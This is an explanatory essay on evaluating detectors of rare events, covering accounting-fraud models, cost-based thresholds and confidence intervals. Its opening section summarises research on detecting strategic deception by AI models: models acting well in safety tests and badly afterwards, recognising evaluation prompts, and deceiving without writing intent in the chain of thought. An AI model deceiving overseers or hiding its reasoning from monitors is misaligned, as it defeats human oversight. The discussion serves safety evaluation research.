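Fraud researchers can be fairly confident about the cases they have, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (Google DeepMind, 2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that people who build deception detectors for AI systems can't. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. A model that did this might behave well in safety tests and badly afterwards. To label a transcript as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do, not just that it wrote something false.

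It can be hard to tell whether deceptive behavior is a strategy or a reflex. A stick insect deceives predators without intending to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may just be responding to the name. To find out, we can vary the situation, particularly what the other person seems to believe, and see whether the behavior changes accordingly.

Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. Because chatbots are normally trained to be honest, researchers often get them to deceive by putting them in a fictional situation. In one example from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a guard who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the guard's posture and tone of voice, as though writing a story. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK, but the model may not have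 been trying to deceive anyone.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK looked like prompts they might receive in real use. Most of the models judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than a set of real ones. When asked who had probably written a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, this is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model may not consider whether a situation is realistic until someone asks.

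A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop that identity. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed the model's belief about itself. A researcher who assumed that the model still believed it was Gemini would label its answers as lies. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, the model almost always returned to its real identity when told that it could stop role-playing.

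Suppose a test set has 100 transcripts labeled deceptive, but half of them are role-play. A detector that flags every real deception and ignores the role-play has a measured TPR of 50%. So does a detector that flags all the role-play and misses every real deception. The researcher can't tell which detector is better without better labels.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of its motives. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but the researcher still has to establish what the model believed and decide whether lines spoken by a fictional character count.

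Labels could also come from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is seldom in doubt, and Smith and colleagues consider this approach sound for the models they discuss. But if a model deceives without writing down its intention, this approach labels the transcript honest and puts it among the controls, like an undiscovered fraud. A detector could do well on such a test by recognizing only written intentions, which anyone could find by reading the chain of thought. Future models might reason without writing in plain language, or might learn not to write down an intention to deceive.

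Researchers who fine-tune a model to lie, or to hold a particular false belief, still can't be sure they know the right label in advance. Training a model to lie more often may only give it a new reflex. Training it on invented documents that treat a false claim as true does not always produce the belief, so researchers have to check with the same uncertain methods as before. Checking is harder if the model has also learned to conceal the belief.

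Another option is to study models in more realistic tasks, where they act as well as talk. An action that contradicts what a model says is better evidence of what it believes than a second statement. But realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations, and Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time did not deceive strategically in such tasks at all.

Finally, researchers can train a detector on simple kinds of deception and hope that it also works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can find out whether this has worked without some confidently labeled examples, though they don't claim that it will fail.

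Their argument is persuasive for the TPR but applies less to the FPR. If strategic deception is rare in ordinary conversations, a developer can use those conversations as controls to measure the detector's FPR, except perhaps at very strict thresholds. The developer can also make a narrower claim about the TPR. A TPR of 80% on lies that the researcher instructed the model to tell is a valid result for instructed lies, as long as nobody presents it as the TPR for strategic deception.

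### The same fraud in training and test data

A detector's measured TPR can also be too high because the detector recognizes items from its training data. In accounting data this can happen even if nobody resamples before the split, because many frauds last for years and each year is a separate case. This problem was the central issue in a long-running dispute about one fraud detector.

In 2020, Bao, Ke and three colleagues published *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms* in the *Journal of Accounting Research*. Their cases were misstatements that the SEC had detected, and their model used only readily available financial data so that anyone could apply it cheaply to any listed firm (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). They used RUSBoost, which combines many decision trees and discards controls at random during training. For each year from 2003 to 2008, they trained the model on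 data ending two years earlier and flagged the 1% of firms with the highest scores.

RUSBoost identified 16 fraudulent firm-years, compared with 9 for a logistic regression based on the work of Dechow and colleagues. It also scored 75% higher on NDCG@k, which gives more weight to cases closer to the top of the ranking. Bao and colleagues considered this measure more useful to regulators than the AUROC.

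Bao and colleagues knew that long frauds could be a problem. The median fraud in their data lasted two years, and some lasted much longer. If a firm misstated its accounts from 2000 to 2004, a model trained on data up to 2001 and tested on 2003 has two years of the same fraud in its training data. It may recognize the firm instead of the signs of fraud, and a flexible model such as RUSBoost can do this more easily than a logistic regression. Bao and colleagues wrote that they had therefore relabeled the training years of such frauds as honest.

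Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that this had not happened for every fraud. The code compared fraud identifiers in the training and test data, but 17 of the 413 frauds had two identifiers. These frauds had a gap in the data because some accounting figures were missing for a year. Delphi Corporation, for example, had one identifier in the training data and another in the test data, so its earlier years kept their fraud label. Ten of the 16 hits came from these 17 frauds.

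Walker restored a single identifier for each fraud and ran the code again. The number of hits fell to 9 and the precision to 2.5%, slightly below the 2.63% that Bao and colleagues had reported for the logistic regression. He concluded that the older model performed better. Both models had 9 hits, so it would be fairer to call this a tie, but the large improvement had disappeared.

Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021) replied in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”* that they had found no evidence that the issue altered their paper's inferences. According to Walker's *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (2021), they objected that he had not chosen a new number of trees after changing the labels. When they did so themselves, RUSBoost had 10 hits, one more than Walker had found, and a lower NDCG@k than the logistic regression. They also accused him of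 ignoring their results for other test periods. Walker answered that they had called 2003 to 2008 their primary test sample in the original article.

In 2022 Bao and colleagues published an erratum acknowledging that an error had left the fraud labels on about 10% of the frauds spanning the training and test periods, which had improved the model's performance. The table shows the results for 2003 to 2008, with the erratum's figures as Gow reports them. The logistic regression's AUROCs and its first NDCG@k follow from the percentage differences he quotes.

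| | Hits | Precision | NDCG@k | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUSBoost, original article | 16 | 4.5% | 0.049 | 0.725 |
| RUSBoost, rerun on the published data | 15 | 4.2% | – | – |
| RUSBoost, rerun with one identifier per fraud | 9 | 2.5% | – | – |
| RUSBoost, erratum | 10 | – | 0.0237 | 0.723 |
| Logistic regression, original article | 9 | 2.63% | 0.028 | 0.672 |
| Logistic regression, erratum | 8 | – | 0.0273 | 0.671 |

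The correction halved NDCG@k but barely changed the AUROC. The leak affected only a few firm-years, but it put them at the very top of the ranking, where they counted as hits. RUSBoost still has the higher AUROC, so it may rank firms somewhat better overall. Its advantage among the firms that a regulator would investigate is now two hits at most, and Gow notes that Walker thinks the corrected count should be 8, which would leave no advantage.

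Gow argues that the correction overturns the article's central result and that this is easy to miss in the erratum, partly because it emphasizes the results for 2003 to 2005. He recommends that the journal retract the article and perhaps publish a corrected version. He also doubts that the double identifiers were an accidental coding error, because Bao and colleagues had defended the approach in their 2021 reply. The journal investigated possible misconduct at Walker's request and closed the case in 2023 without finding any. Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research’s Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, criticizes the inquiry for not examining how the error arose. Klein edits *Econ Journal Watch*, which published Walker's articles.

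Relabeling known frauds as honest approximates the labels a real user would have had. An analyst training a model to check accounts from 2003 would not have had the SEC's release on Delphi, which was published in 2006, so Delphi's earlier years would have been controls. The same is true of any fraud that was still undiscovered when the analyst trained the model, even if it had ended before the test year. Relabeling only the frauds that continue into the test year leaves those other undiscovered frauds in the training data with labels the analyst could not have known.

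Bao and colleagues left a two-year gap between training and test data because frauds are first disclosed after about 24 months on average. But their labels come from SEC releases, and an earlier version of their article put the average delay before a release at five years. Gow points out that a five-year gap would have ruled out any test year before 2006. Of the 9 hits left after Walker restored the identifiers, 8 were from 2003 to 2005 and one was from 2006 or later.

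## Choosing a threshold: false alarms against misses

A detector's scores rank the items, but someone has to decide how far down the ranking to flag. Bao and colleagues flagged 1% of firms a year. Dechow and colleagues suggest two thresholds for the F-score, which flag 5% and 36% of firm-years. Lowering a threshold reduces misses only by flagging more items, some of which are controls.

A high TPR may therefore reflect only a low threshold. CoBS Insights' *Predicting fraud before it happens* (2026) describes a model that has correctly identified around 88% of future fraud firms among US listed companies since 2006. Flagging 88% of firms at random would also catch about 88% of the frauds. If 0.6% of firms commit fraud, a TPR of 88% means about 9 false alarms per hit at an FPR of 5%, and about 113 at an FPR of 60%.

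### Expected cost

Let C(miss) be the extra cost of missing a case instead of flagging it, and C(false alarm) the extra cost of flagging a control instead of leaving it alone. Cases are a share π of all items, and the detector misses 1 − TPR of them. Controls are a share 1 − π, and the detector flags a fraction FPR of them. The average cost per item is therefore

expected cost = π·C(miss)·(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)·C(false alarm)·FPR

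Flagging nobody misses every case and costs π·C(miss). Compared with that, the detector saves π·C(miss)·TPR and adds (1 − π)·C(false alarm)·FPR. It is worth using if the saving is larger, which means that

C(miss) / C(false alarm) > [(1 − π) / π] × [FPR / TPR]

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms per hit. It is also the break-even ratio, because the detector is worth using only if one miss does more harm than that many false alarms. Calculating the ratio does not require knowing how much harm either error does.

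The same reasoning gives a rule for a single item. Suppose an item has a probability p of being a case, and that p is calibrated, so that about 3% of the items given a probability of 3% really are cases. Leaving the item alone has an expected cost of p·C(miss), and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C(false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

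If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 30 times as bad, the threshold is 1/31, or 3.2%.

The costs can also differ from item to item. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2020) presents a framework for payment fraud that builds these differing costs into the training of logistic regression and boosted decision trees. Suppose checking a payment costs $5 and a missed fraud costs the bank the full amount. Checking is then worthwhile when the probability of fraud times the amount is more than $5. The bank should check a $5,000 payment with a 0.5% chance of fraud, where the expected loss is $25, and ignore a $20 payment with a 10% chance, where it is $2. When costs differ like this, ranking items by probability alone no longer gives the best order for checking them.

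### What the F-score's thresholds cost

The table applies the cost formula to Model 1 of the F-score, using the cost of one false alarm as the unit. The row for 1.4 is approximate and is based on Dechow and colleagues' finding that 20% of public firms, but just over half of misstating firms, score above 1.4.

| Firm-years flagged | Hits | False alarms | Cost at 30:1 | Cost at 100:1 | Cost at 200:1 | Cost at 300:1 |
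|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 14,820 | 49,400 | 98,800 | 148,200 |
| Above 2.45 | 93 | 6,665 | 18,695 | 46,765 | 86,865 | 126,965 |
| Above 1.4 | 250 | 26,400 | 33,700 | 50,600 | 74,800 | 99,000 |
| Above 1.00 | 339 | 48,282 | 52,932 | 63,782 | 79,282 | 94,782 |
| All | 494 | 132,967 | 132,967 | 132,967 | 132,967 | 132,967 |

If a miss counts as much as 30 false alarms, flagging every firm-year that scores above 1.00 produces a total loss equivalent to 52,932 false alarms, compared with 14,820 for flagging nobody. The threshold of 1.00 is better than flagging nobody only if a miss is more than 142 times as bad as a false alarm. For the threshold of 2.45, a miss must be more than 72 times as bad.

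A threshold can be better than flagging nobody and still be worse than another threshold. A threshold of 1.00 breaks even with flagging nobody when a miss costs 142 times as much as a false alarm, but a threshold of 1.4 has a lower total cost until that ratio reaches about 250, because the firm-years scoring between 1.00 and 1.4 contain about 250 controls for every case. The break-even ratio for 1.00 is lower because it also counts the firm-years above 1.4, which have fewer controls per case. The rule for single items gives a similar answer. An F-score of 1.00 corresponds to a probability of 0.37%, and flagging an item with that probability is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 269 false alarms.

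At a 30:1 cost ratio of misses to false alarms, the threshold probability is 3.2%, which corresponds to an F-score of about 8.7. Flagging a few firm-years with extreme scores might therefore still be worthwhile, even though using either of the recommended thresholds is not.

A balanced sample can't be used to choose a policy, because it can make flagging every company look better than using the detector. With all 494 cases and 494 random controls, the same detector at a threshold of 1.00 would give 155 misses and about 179 false alarms. If a miss counts as much as 30 false alarms, these errors total about 4,829 units, against 14,820 for flagging nobody, so the detector looks well worth using. But flagging all 988 firm-years would total only 494 units, and nobody would propose to investigate every company in the country.

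### Why a cut-off of 0.5 has no fixed meaning

Many studies flag an item when its predicted probability is above 0.5. If that probability is correct for the population, this cut-off suits a user who considers a miss as bad as a false alarm. After training on a balanced sample, a score of 0.5 means a population probability of only π, the prevalence, so the cut-off suits a user who considers a miss as bad as (1 − π)/π false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.37%, that is 269 false alarms. The F-score's threshold of 1.00 is the same cut-off on a different scale.

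The implied ratio depends on the prevalence and the sampling design, not on a deliberate choice. With one random control per case and a cut-off of 0.5, it would be 999 at a prevalence of 0.1% and about 60 at 1.6%. With five random controls per case, the same cut-off implies a ratio of 54 at a prevalence of 0.37%. Matching makes the ratio vary within one sample. In the invented population of large and small firms, a cut-off of 0.5 for a model trained on size-matched pairs implies that a miss counts as much as 49 false alarms at a large firm and 499 at a small one.

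Choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy has the same effect. It minimizes the sum of the miss rate and the FPR, which is proportional to the expected loss if a miss is (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm. Someone might weigh the two errors this way, but they should do so deliberately.

### Three rules for setting a threshold

Minimizing expected cost requires π, the cost ratio, and either calibrated probabilities or the TPR and FPR at each threshold. An error in any of these moves the threshold. The formula also assumes that the thousandth false alarm does as much harm as the first. Later ones may do more harm, for instance if reviewers who see few real cases start to dismiss flags without reading them.

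The Neyman-Pearson rule does not use costs. The user sets the highest FPR they will accept and looks for the detector with the highest TPR within that limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, one group of firm-years contains 10% of the cases and 1% of the controls, and a second group contains 20% of the cases and 5% of the controls. Flagging only the second group reaches the limit with a TPR of 20%. Flagging the first group and four-fifths of the second also reaches the limit, but gives a TPR of 26%. The best strategy is always to start with the items whose characteristics are most frequent among cases relative to controls, and continue until the FPR reaches the limit. A calibrated probability ranks items in the same order, so the user can apply the rule by setting a threshold on that probability.

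Setting the threshold by an FPR limit requires only the scores of representative controls, so it is useful when cases are scarce. Karne used this rule to set each monitor to flag 1% of harmless prompts. It fails if the controls aren't representative, as with matched controls, or if they change after the user sets the threshold, as can happen when a deployed AI detector's traffic changes. An FPR limit can also sound stricter than it is. The F-score's threshold of 2.45 has an FPR of only 5%, but with the same TPR, the FPR would have to be below 2.1% for the detector to be worth using at 30:1.

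A capacity rule flags as many items as reviewers can check, starting with the highest scores. It uses only the ranking and the number of reviews, so errors in π or in the level of the probabilities don't change which items are flagged. An average year in the data of Dechow and colleagues has about 5,600 firm-years and 21 known misstatements. A regulator able to review 280 firm-years annually would be using roughly the threshold of 2.45 and would find about four misstatements a year.

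The weakness of the capacity rule is that it sets the number of reviews without regard to how much fraud there is. The regulator would open 280 reviews in a year whether there were no misstatements or a wave of fraud. The rule is also hard to apply when decisions can't wait. A bank has to approve or stop a card payment within seconds, before it knows how the day's other payments will score, so it must estimate a threshold from past data and accept that the number of flags will vary.

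The rules respond differently when prevalence changes. Suppose prevalence halves but cases and controls otherwise look the same. Under the Neyman-Pearson rule, the threshold doesn't change, so there are about as many false alarms and half as many hits. Under the capacity rule, the number of flags doesn't change, so more of the flagged items are controls. A user who minimizes expected cost and updates π will flag fewer items, because every item's probability of being a case has fallen.

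Where both costs and capacity matter, it makes sense to combine the rules. Reviewers can take the items in descending order of probability until they run out of time or reach one whose probability is too low to justify a review. If they run out of time well before reaching such an item, it may be worth hiring more reviewers.

### The M-score's cut-off

The M-score is one of the few fraud detectors whose usual threshold is supported by an argument about costs. The score is a weighted sum of eight financial ratios, and the normal curve converts it into a probability of manipulation. CFA Institute's *Detecting Earnings Manipulation and Fraud* (2013) explains that Beneish and his colleagues flagged firms scoring −1.78 or above, a probability of at least 3.75%. By the rule for single items, this threshold is right if a miss costs about 26 times as much as a false alarm.

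Feng and colleagues trace the ratio to Beneish's finding that manipulators' shares lost about 40% in the quarter of discovery, while listed firms earn an average return of 1% to 2%. Holding a manipulator's shares therefore costs an investor 20 to 40 times as much as wrongly avoiding an honest firm. The estimated cost of avoiding an honest firm is doubtful, because the investor can buy shares in another firm and earn about the same. A false alarm would then cost less than 1% to 2%, and the ratio would be higher than 40:1.

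Beneish (2023), in *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, gives the scores of several companies that later collapsed or turned out to have committed fraud. The last column of the table, calculated from the rule for single items, shows how many times as bad as a false alarm a miss must be to justify flagging the company.

| Company and year | M-score | Probability | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
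| Kangmei Pharmaceutical, 2017 | −1.109 | 13.4% | 6 |
| Wirecard, 2017 | −1.161 | 12.3% | 7 |
| Satyam, 2008 | −1.835 | 3.3% | 29 |
| Carillion, 2016 | −2.113 | 1.7% | 57 |
| WorldCom, 2001 | −2.654 | 0.4% | 250 |

Satyam, an Indian outsourcing company, scored just below the threshold in 2008, although it had scored well above it in 2006 and 2007. A user who considered a miss 30 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 26 times, would have lowered the threshold to about −1.85 and flagged the company. To justify a threshold low enough to catch WorldCom, a user would have had to consider a miss 250 times as bad as a false alarm.

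According to the CFA Institute, Beneish's model misclassified 50% of manipulators and 7.2% of innocent firms in a holdout sample. Whether those error rates are acceptable depends on the prevalence of manipulation. At a prevalence of 0.6%, the model gives 24 false alarms per hit, which is acceptable if a miss costs 30 times as much as a false alarm. At the 0.37% found by Dechow and colleagues, it gives 39, which is too many at that cost ratio. Beneish also matched his controls, so the false positive rate among firms in general could be different.

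### Accrual models and the 90% figure

Feng and colleagues think that accounting researchers worry too much about false alarms. Publishing a false finding of manipulation is embarrassing for a journal, so researchers refine their methods to avoid that error. Auditors have different incentives. They lose little by doing extra work on a suspicion that comes to nothing, but investors and regulators may pursue them for missing an overstatement.

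Feng and colleagues compared their own score for overstated earnings, the EM-score, mainly with models of unexpected accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it hasn't yet received in cash. The modified Jones model predicts a company's normal accruals from its change in revenue and its property, plant and equipment, and treats actual accruals far above that prediction as a warning. The modified Dechow-Dichev model relies more on cash flows. The comparison used 573 manipulators with their matched controls and cost ratios from 10:1 to 50:1.

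They report that the accrual models classify about 90% of the sample correctly, with a false positive rate of 7% and a miss rate of 84%. But the sample has one manipulator for every five controls, so those error rates would give an accuracy of about 80%. The published figures instead weight the error rates by the assumed share of fraud. At 2% fraud, the modified Jones model catches 24.5% of manipulators and correctly clears 88.49% of controls, so its reported accuracy of 87.21% is 0.02 × 24.5 + 0.98 × 88.49. Flagging nobody would be 98% accurate at that share, so 90% accuracy is not evidence that any of these models performs well.

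The next table applies the standard cost formula to the error rates that Feng and colleagues report at a 2% fraud rate. Costs are per 100 firms, with one false alarm counted as 1.

| Detector | Miss rate | FPR | Accuracy | False alarms per hit | Cost at 10:1 | Cost at 30:1 | Cost at 50:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-score | 25.0% | 51.8% | 48.8% | 34 | 56 | 66 | 76 |
| Modified Jones | 75.5% | 11.5% | 87.2% | 23 | 26 | 57 | 87 |
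| Modified Dechow-Dichev | 85.0% | 4.9% | 93.5% | 16 | 22 | 56 | 90 |
| Flag nobody | 100% | 0% | 98.0% | – | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Flag everybody | 0% | 100% | 2.0% | 49 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the accrual models are far less useful than the EM-score because they catch so few overstatements. The table supports this only when a miss costs much more than a false alarm. The EM-score costs less than the modified Jones model only once that ratio reaches about 39:1, and at 10:1 it costs nearly three times as much as flagging nobody. It catches 75% of manipulators mainly because it flags more than half of all firms.

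The thresholds also look wrong. The paper's printed cost formula multiplies the FPR by the share of fraudulent reports and the miss rate by the share of honest ones, the reverse of the standard formula. This seems to have affected the results. A threshold that minimizes cost should fall or stay the same when the cost of misses rises, but at 4% fraud, raising the cost ratio from 30:1 to 40:1 increases the modified Jones threshold from 0.12 to 0.32 and the miss rate from 80.5% to 93.25%. The printed formula produces this jump if the higher cost is assigned to false alarms.

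The comparison doesn't show which detector is best when each uses the threshold that minimizes its expected loss from false alarms and misses. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on these numbers and may well be right, but the paper's evidence for it is weaker than it appears.

### Results over a range of assumptions

In *Financial Statement Fraud Detection* (2011), Perols compared six kinds of model under different misclassification costs and ratios of fraud to nonfraud firms. Logistic regression and support vector machines (which look for the boundary that best separates two groups) performed well relative to a neural network and three methods based on decision trees or combinations of models. Perols found this somewhat surprising, since logistic regression is among the oldest and simplest methods. Testing under several assumptions makes the result more useful, because a model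 that performs best at only one cost ratio may suit very few users.

Jokinen (2019), in *Predicting the type of financial statement fraud*, shows how much assumptions about fraud rates and costs can change a single model's results. He fitted a logistic regression to 347 fraudulent and 58,892 other financial statements, and chose the lowest-cost threshold for fraud rates from 0.1% to 10% and cost ratios from 1:1 to 100:1. The TPR ranged from 1.4% to 42%, and accuracy from 81% to 99%, while the AUROC was 0.71 throughout. A reader told only that the model "catches 42% of frauds" would not know that this requires a high cost ratio, a high fraud rate or both.

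Jokinen's precision was never above 3.5%. He must have calculated it at the 0.6% share of fraud in his data, because at a fraud rate of 10% even random selection would have a precision of 10%. At the threshold with a TPR of 42%, the FPR is about 19% and the precision 1.3%. If 10% of statements were fraudulent, precision at that threshold would be about 20%. A study that varies the fraud rate when choosing thresholds should also report precision at each rate.

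### Auditors, investors and regulators

Beneish and Vorst (2022), in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, estimated what errors cost instead of assuming a ratio. They compared seven fraud models and found that even the best produce more than 100 false alarms for each fraud they detect. They judged all seven too costly for auditors, even among firms where misreporting is more likely. For investors, only the M-score and the F-score at higher cut-offs gave a net benefit. Several models were worthwhile for regulators.

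According to Beneish's 2023 talk, catching a fraud saves an auditor $156 million and a false alarm costs $1.2 million on average, so the auditor breaks even at 130 false alarms per fraud caught. At a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 40%, the models would catch 217 of about 310 fraud firms and raise 54,400 false alarms among about 136,000 other observations, or 251 false alarms per fraud caught. Catching the frauds would save $33.85 billion, but the false alarms would cost $65.28 billion. With the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall to about 21% for the auditor to break even.

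The median benefit per fraud is much lower than the average, at $6.5 million, so a few enormous frauds must account for most of the average benefit. The median cost of a false alarm is $0.3 million, which makes the ratio of the medians 22:1. A model that caught 70% of frauds but missed the largest ones would save much less than $33.85 billion, while one that caught only the largest could save more than it costs even at a far lower TPR. The calculation also appears to count each fraud firm once but each honest firm once for every year. If an auditor can clear the same client more cheaply the second time, the calculation overstates the cost of false alarms.

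Auditors' reluctance stems from concern about litigation as well as the cost of extra work. The Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, quotes him as saying that auditors' lawyers resisted fraud models because they were concerned about litigation over false positives. He tried to improve the M-score for audit firms but couldn't raise its success rate without causing more false alarms. Newer models nearly doubled the M-score's success rate but produced many more false alarms. In the school's example of 10,000 firms with 60 frauds, they catch 42 and wrongly flag 3,976.

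In the working paper, Beneish and Vorst (2021) add that models other than the M-score pay off for investors only in subsamples with an extreme risk of misreporting. Some caution about a ranking that favors the M-score is reasonable, since Beneish designed it. But the article went through peer review, and it rates the M-score as poorly for auditors as it does the other models.

The number of investigations regulators can open limits the cost of their false alarms. Beneish and Vorst also estimate that a wrongly accused firm loses relatively little market value. They measured this from the denial of freedom of information requests, presumably because a denial can suggest that an investigation is under way. But limited capacity also limits how many frauds regulators can find. At 100 false alarms per hit, 100 investigations would find about one fraud. A regulator needs a detector that does much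 better than that among the firms it ranks highest, and an average over all flagged firms doesn't show whether it does.

### When the costs are unknown

Anyone who uses a detector has to choose a threshold, and every threshold implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. An analyst who uses the F-score at 1.00 treats a miss as worth about 269 false alarms, even if they have never considered the question. Some people think developers should report only error rates, because nobody can say exactly what a missed fraud costs and it may seem wrong to weigh an investor's savings against an honest company's reputation. But leaving costs out of the report doesn't remove the trade-off for whoever sets the threshold.

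The break-even ratio makes the choice easier because a regulator can use it without estimating the harm from a missed misstatement. With the F-score's ratio of 142, the regulator only has to decide whether it would open 142 needless investigations to find one more misstatement. Many people could decide that with some confidence, even if they couldn't name the most they would accept.

A range of cost ratios is often enough to choose a threshold. Beneish estimated a range of 20:1 to 40:1 for investors, which is entirely below the break-even ratio of 72:1, so an investor who accepts that range should use neither of the F-score's recommended thresholds. The range for an auditor is less helpful because the median and average costs give ratios of 22:1 and 130:1, one below the break-even and one above it. It would be worth finding out more about the auditor's costs before deciding.

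The break-even ratio varies with prevalence. If the SEC finds only a third of misstatements and the F-score flags the others at the same rate as the known ones, a threshold of 1.00 would produce about 47 false alarms per hit instead of 142. The ratio also depends on how often reviewers recognize the misstatements that are flagged. If they recognize only half, the number of false alarms per useful hit doubles from 142 to about 285.

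Some objections to weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from misses are about who bears it. Beneish and Vorst found that an auditor, an investor and a regulator can each reach a different conclusion about the same detector. These parties' calculations may all leave out some of the harm to a falsely suspected company. Someone who thinks no gain to investors could justify accusing more than a certain share of honest companies can set that share as a limit on the FPR. They should still work out the number of false alarms per hit at that limit, because a flagged company will want to know how likely the flag is to be right.

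## Uncertainty when true cases are few

The break-even calculations treat the TPR and FPR as known, but researchers estimate both from samples, and a sample for a rare event may include only a few dozen true cases. If a detector catches 27 of 30 cases, its measured TPR is 90%. But a detector with a true TPR of 80% would catch at least 27 of 30 about one time in eight.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For a detector that caught 27 of 30 cases, the 95% interval runs from 73% to 98%. The lower limit is the TPR at which the detector would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 27 or more cases, and the upper limit is the TPR at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 27 or fewer. With four times as many cases and the same measured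 TPR, the interval would be about half as wide, from 83% to 95%.

The usual textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 79% to 101%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that this interval is unreliable, especially for rates near 0 or 1. If the true rate is 0.5%, a nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 items, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. Coverage drops because, with 592 items, the interval from a sample with one event falls just short of 0.5%, and such samples are common.

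Brown and colleagues also call the exact interval "wastefully conservative", because it contains the true rate more often than the stated level requires. For small samples they recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval. The Wilson interval for 27 of 30 is 74% to 97%. In favor of the exact interval, *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) points out that its coverage never falls below the stated level. An interval that is slightly too wide seems better than one that is too narrow when claiming that a detector is good enough to rely on.

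### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on n controls. If its true FPR is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

upper 95% limit = 3 / n

By the rule of three, when no events occur in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event rate is about 3/n, where 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided n is above 30. Zero false alarms in 300 controls therefore supports only the claim that the FPR is below about 1%. A claim that it is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 controls with no false alarms.

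The rule gives a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided exact interval is higher, at about 3.7 / n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

A developer who needs to show an FPR below 0.1% should plan for more than 3,000 controls, because even a good detector may raise a false alarm. A detector with a true FPR of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of raising none among 3,000 controls. After one false alarm, the developer would need about 4,700 controls to support the same claim, and after two, about 6,300.

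### Small errors in the FPR, large errors in precision

Suppose the prevalence is 0.4% and a detector caught 27 of 30 cases with no false alarms on 300 random controls. The table shows the precision for several TPR and FPR values compatible with these results.

| True FPR | Precision if TPR is 73% | Precision if TPR is 90% | Precision if TPR is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 27% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 78% | 80% |
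| 0.01% | 97% | 97% | 98% |

Uncertainty about the TPR changes precision by at most a few points, but uncertainty about the FPR leaves open whether the detector's flags are usually wrong or almost always right. A developer with a limited labeling budget who wants to know the precision should therefore label more controls rather than more cases, even if 30 cases seems too few.

Altman's first test of the Z-score has the same problem. The model wrongly flagged one of 33 healthy firms, an FPR of 3% with an exact interval from 0.1% to 16%. At the model's TPR of 94% and a failure rate of 0.4%, that interval means precision could be anywhere from 2% to 83%. This range covers only sampling error, not the effects of matching or of testing on the training firms.

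Using the worst limit for every rate, as in the table's 23%, is too cautious, because a detector whose TPR and FPR were both at those limits would produce results this good only about once in 800 tests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends a Bayesian calculation instead, which starts from a distribution of plausible rates and updates it with the data. The starting distribution matters a lot when the sample contains no false positives. The uniform and Jeffreys distributions, both commonly used to express no prior knowledge, give average FPRs of 0.33% and 0.17% after 300 controls with no false positives. At a TPR of 90%, these FPRs correspond to precisions of 52% and 69%. The paper therefore advises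 using whatever information is available, such as results from similar detectors. Without such information, it is probably best to report the precision at several FPRs, as in the table.

### Items that share a source

These intervals assume that the items are independent, but items from one source often aren't. Three years of one fraud involve the same company and often the same accounting trick, and ten prompts written from one template share most of their wording. A detector that catches one item from a source will probably catch the others, so the extra items add less evidence than the same number of independent items would.

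At the extreme, the 30 cases could be 10 frauds lasting three years each, with the detector catching either every year of a fraud or none. Detecting 27 of 30 firm-years would then mean detecting 9 of 10 frauds, and the exact interval would run from 55% to almost 100%. If the 300 controls came from 30 templates and all prompts from a template got the same result, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 10% instead of 1%.

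Most data fall between full independence and this extreme. If each source supplies m items and the correlation between results from the same source is ρ, the sample is worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent items. With three years per fraud and a correlation of 0.5, 30 firm-years are worth about 15.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for this without an estimate of ρ. The researcher draws sources at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, keeps all the items from each source drawn, and recalculates the TPR. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This interval is usually wider than one from resampling single items, because a whole source enters or leaves the sample at once.

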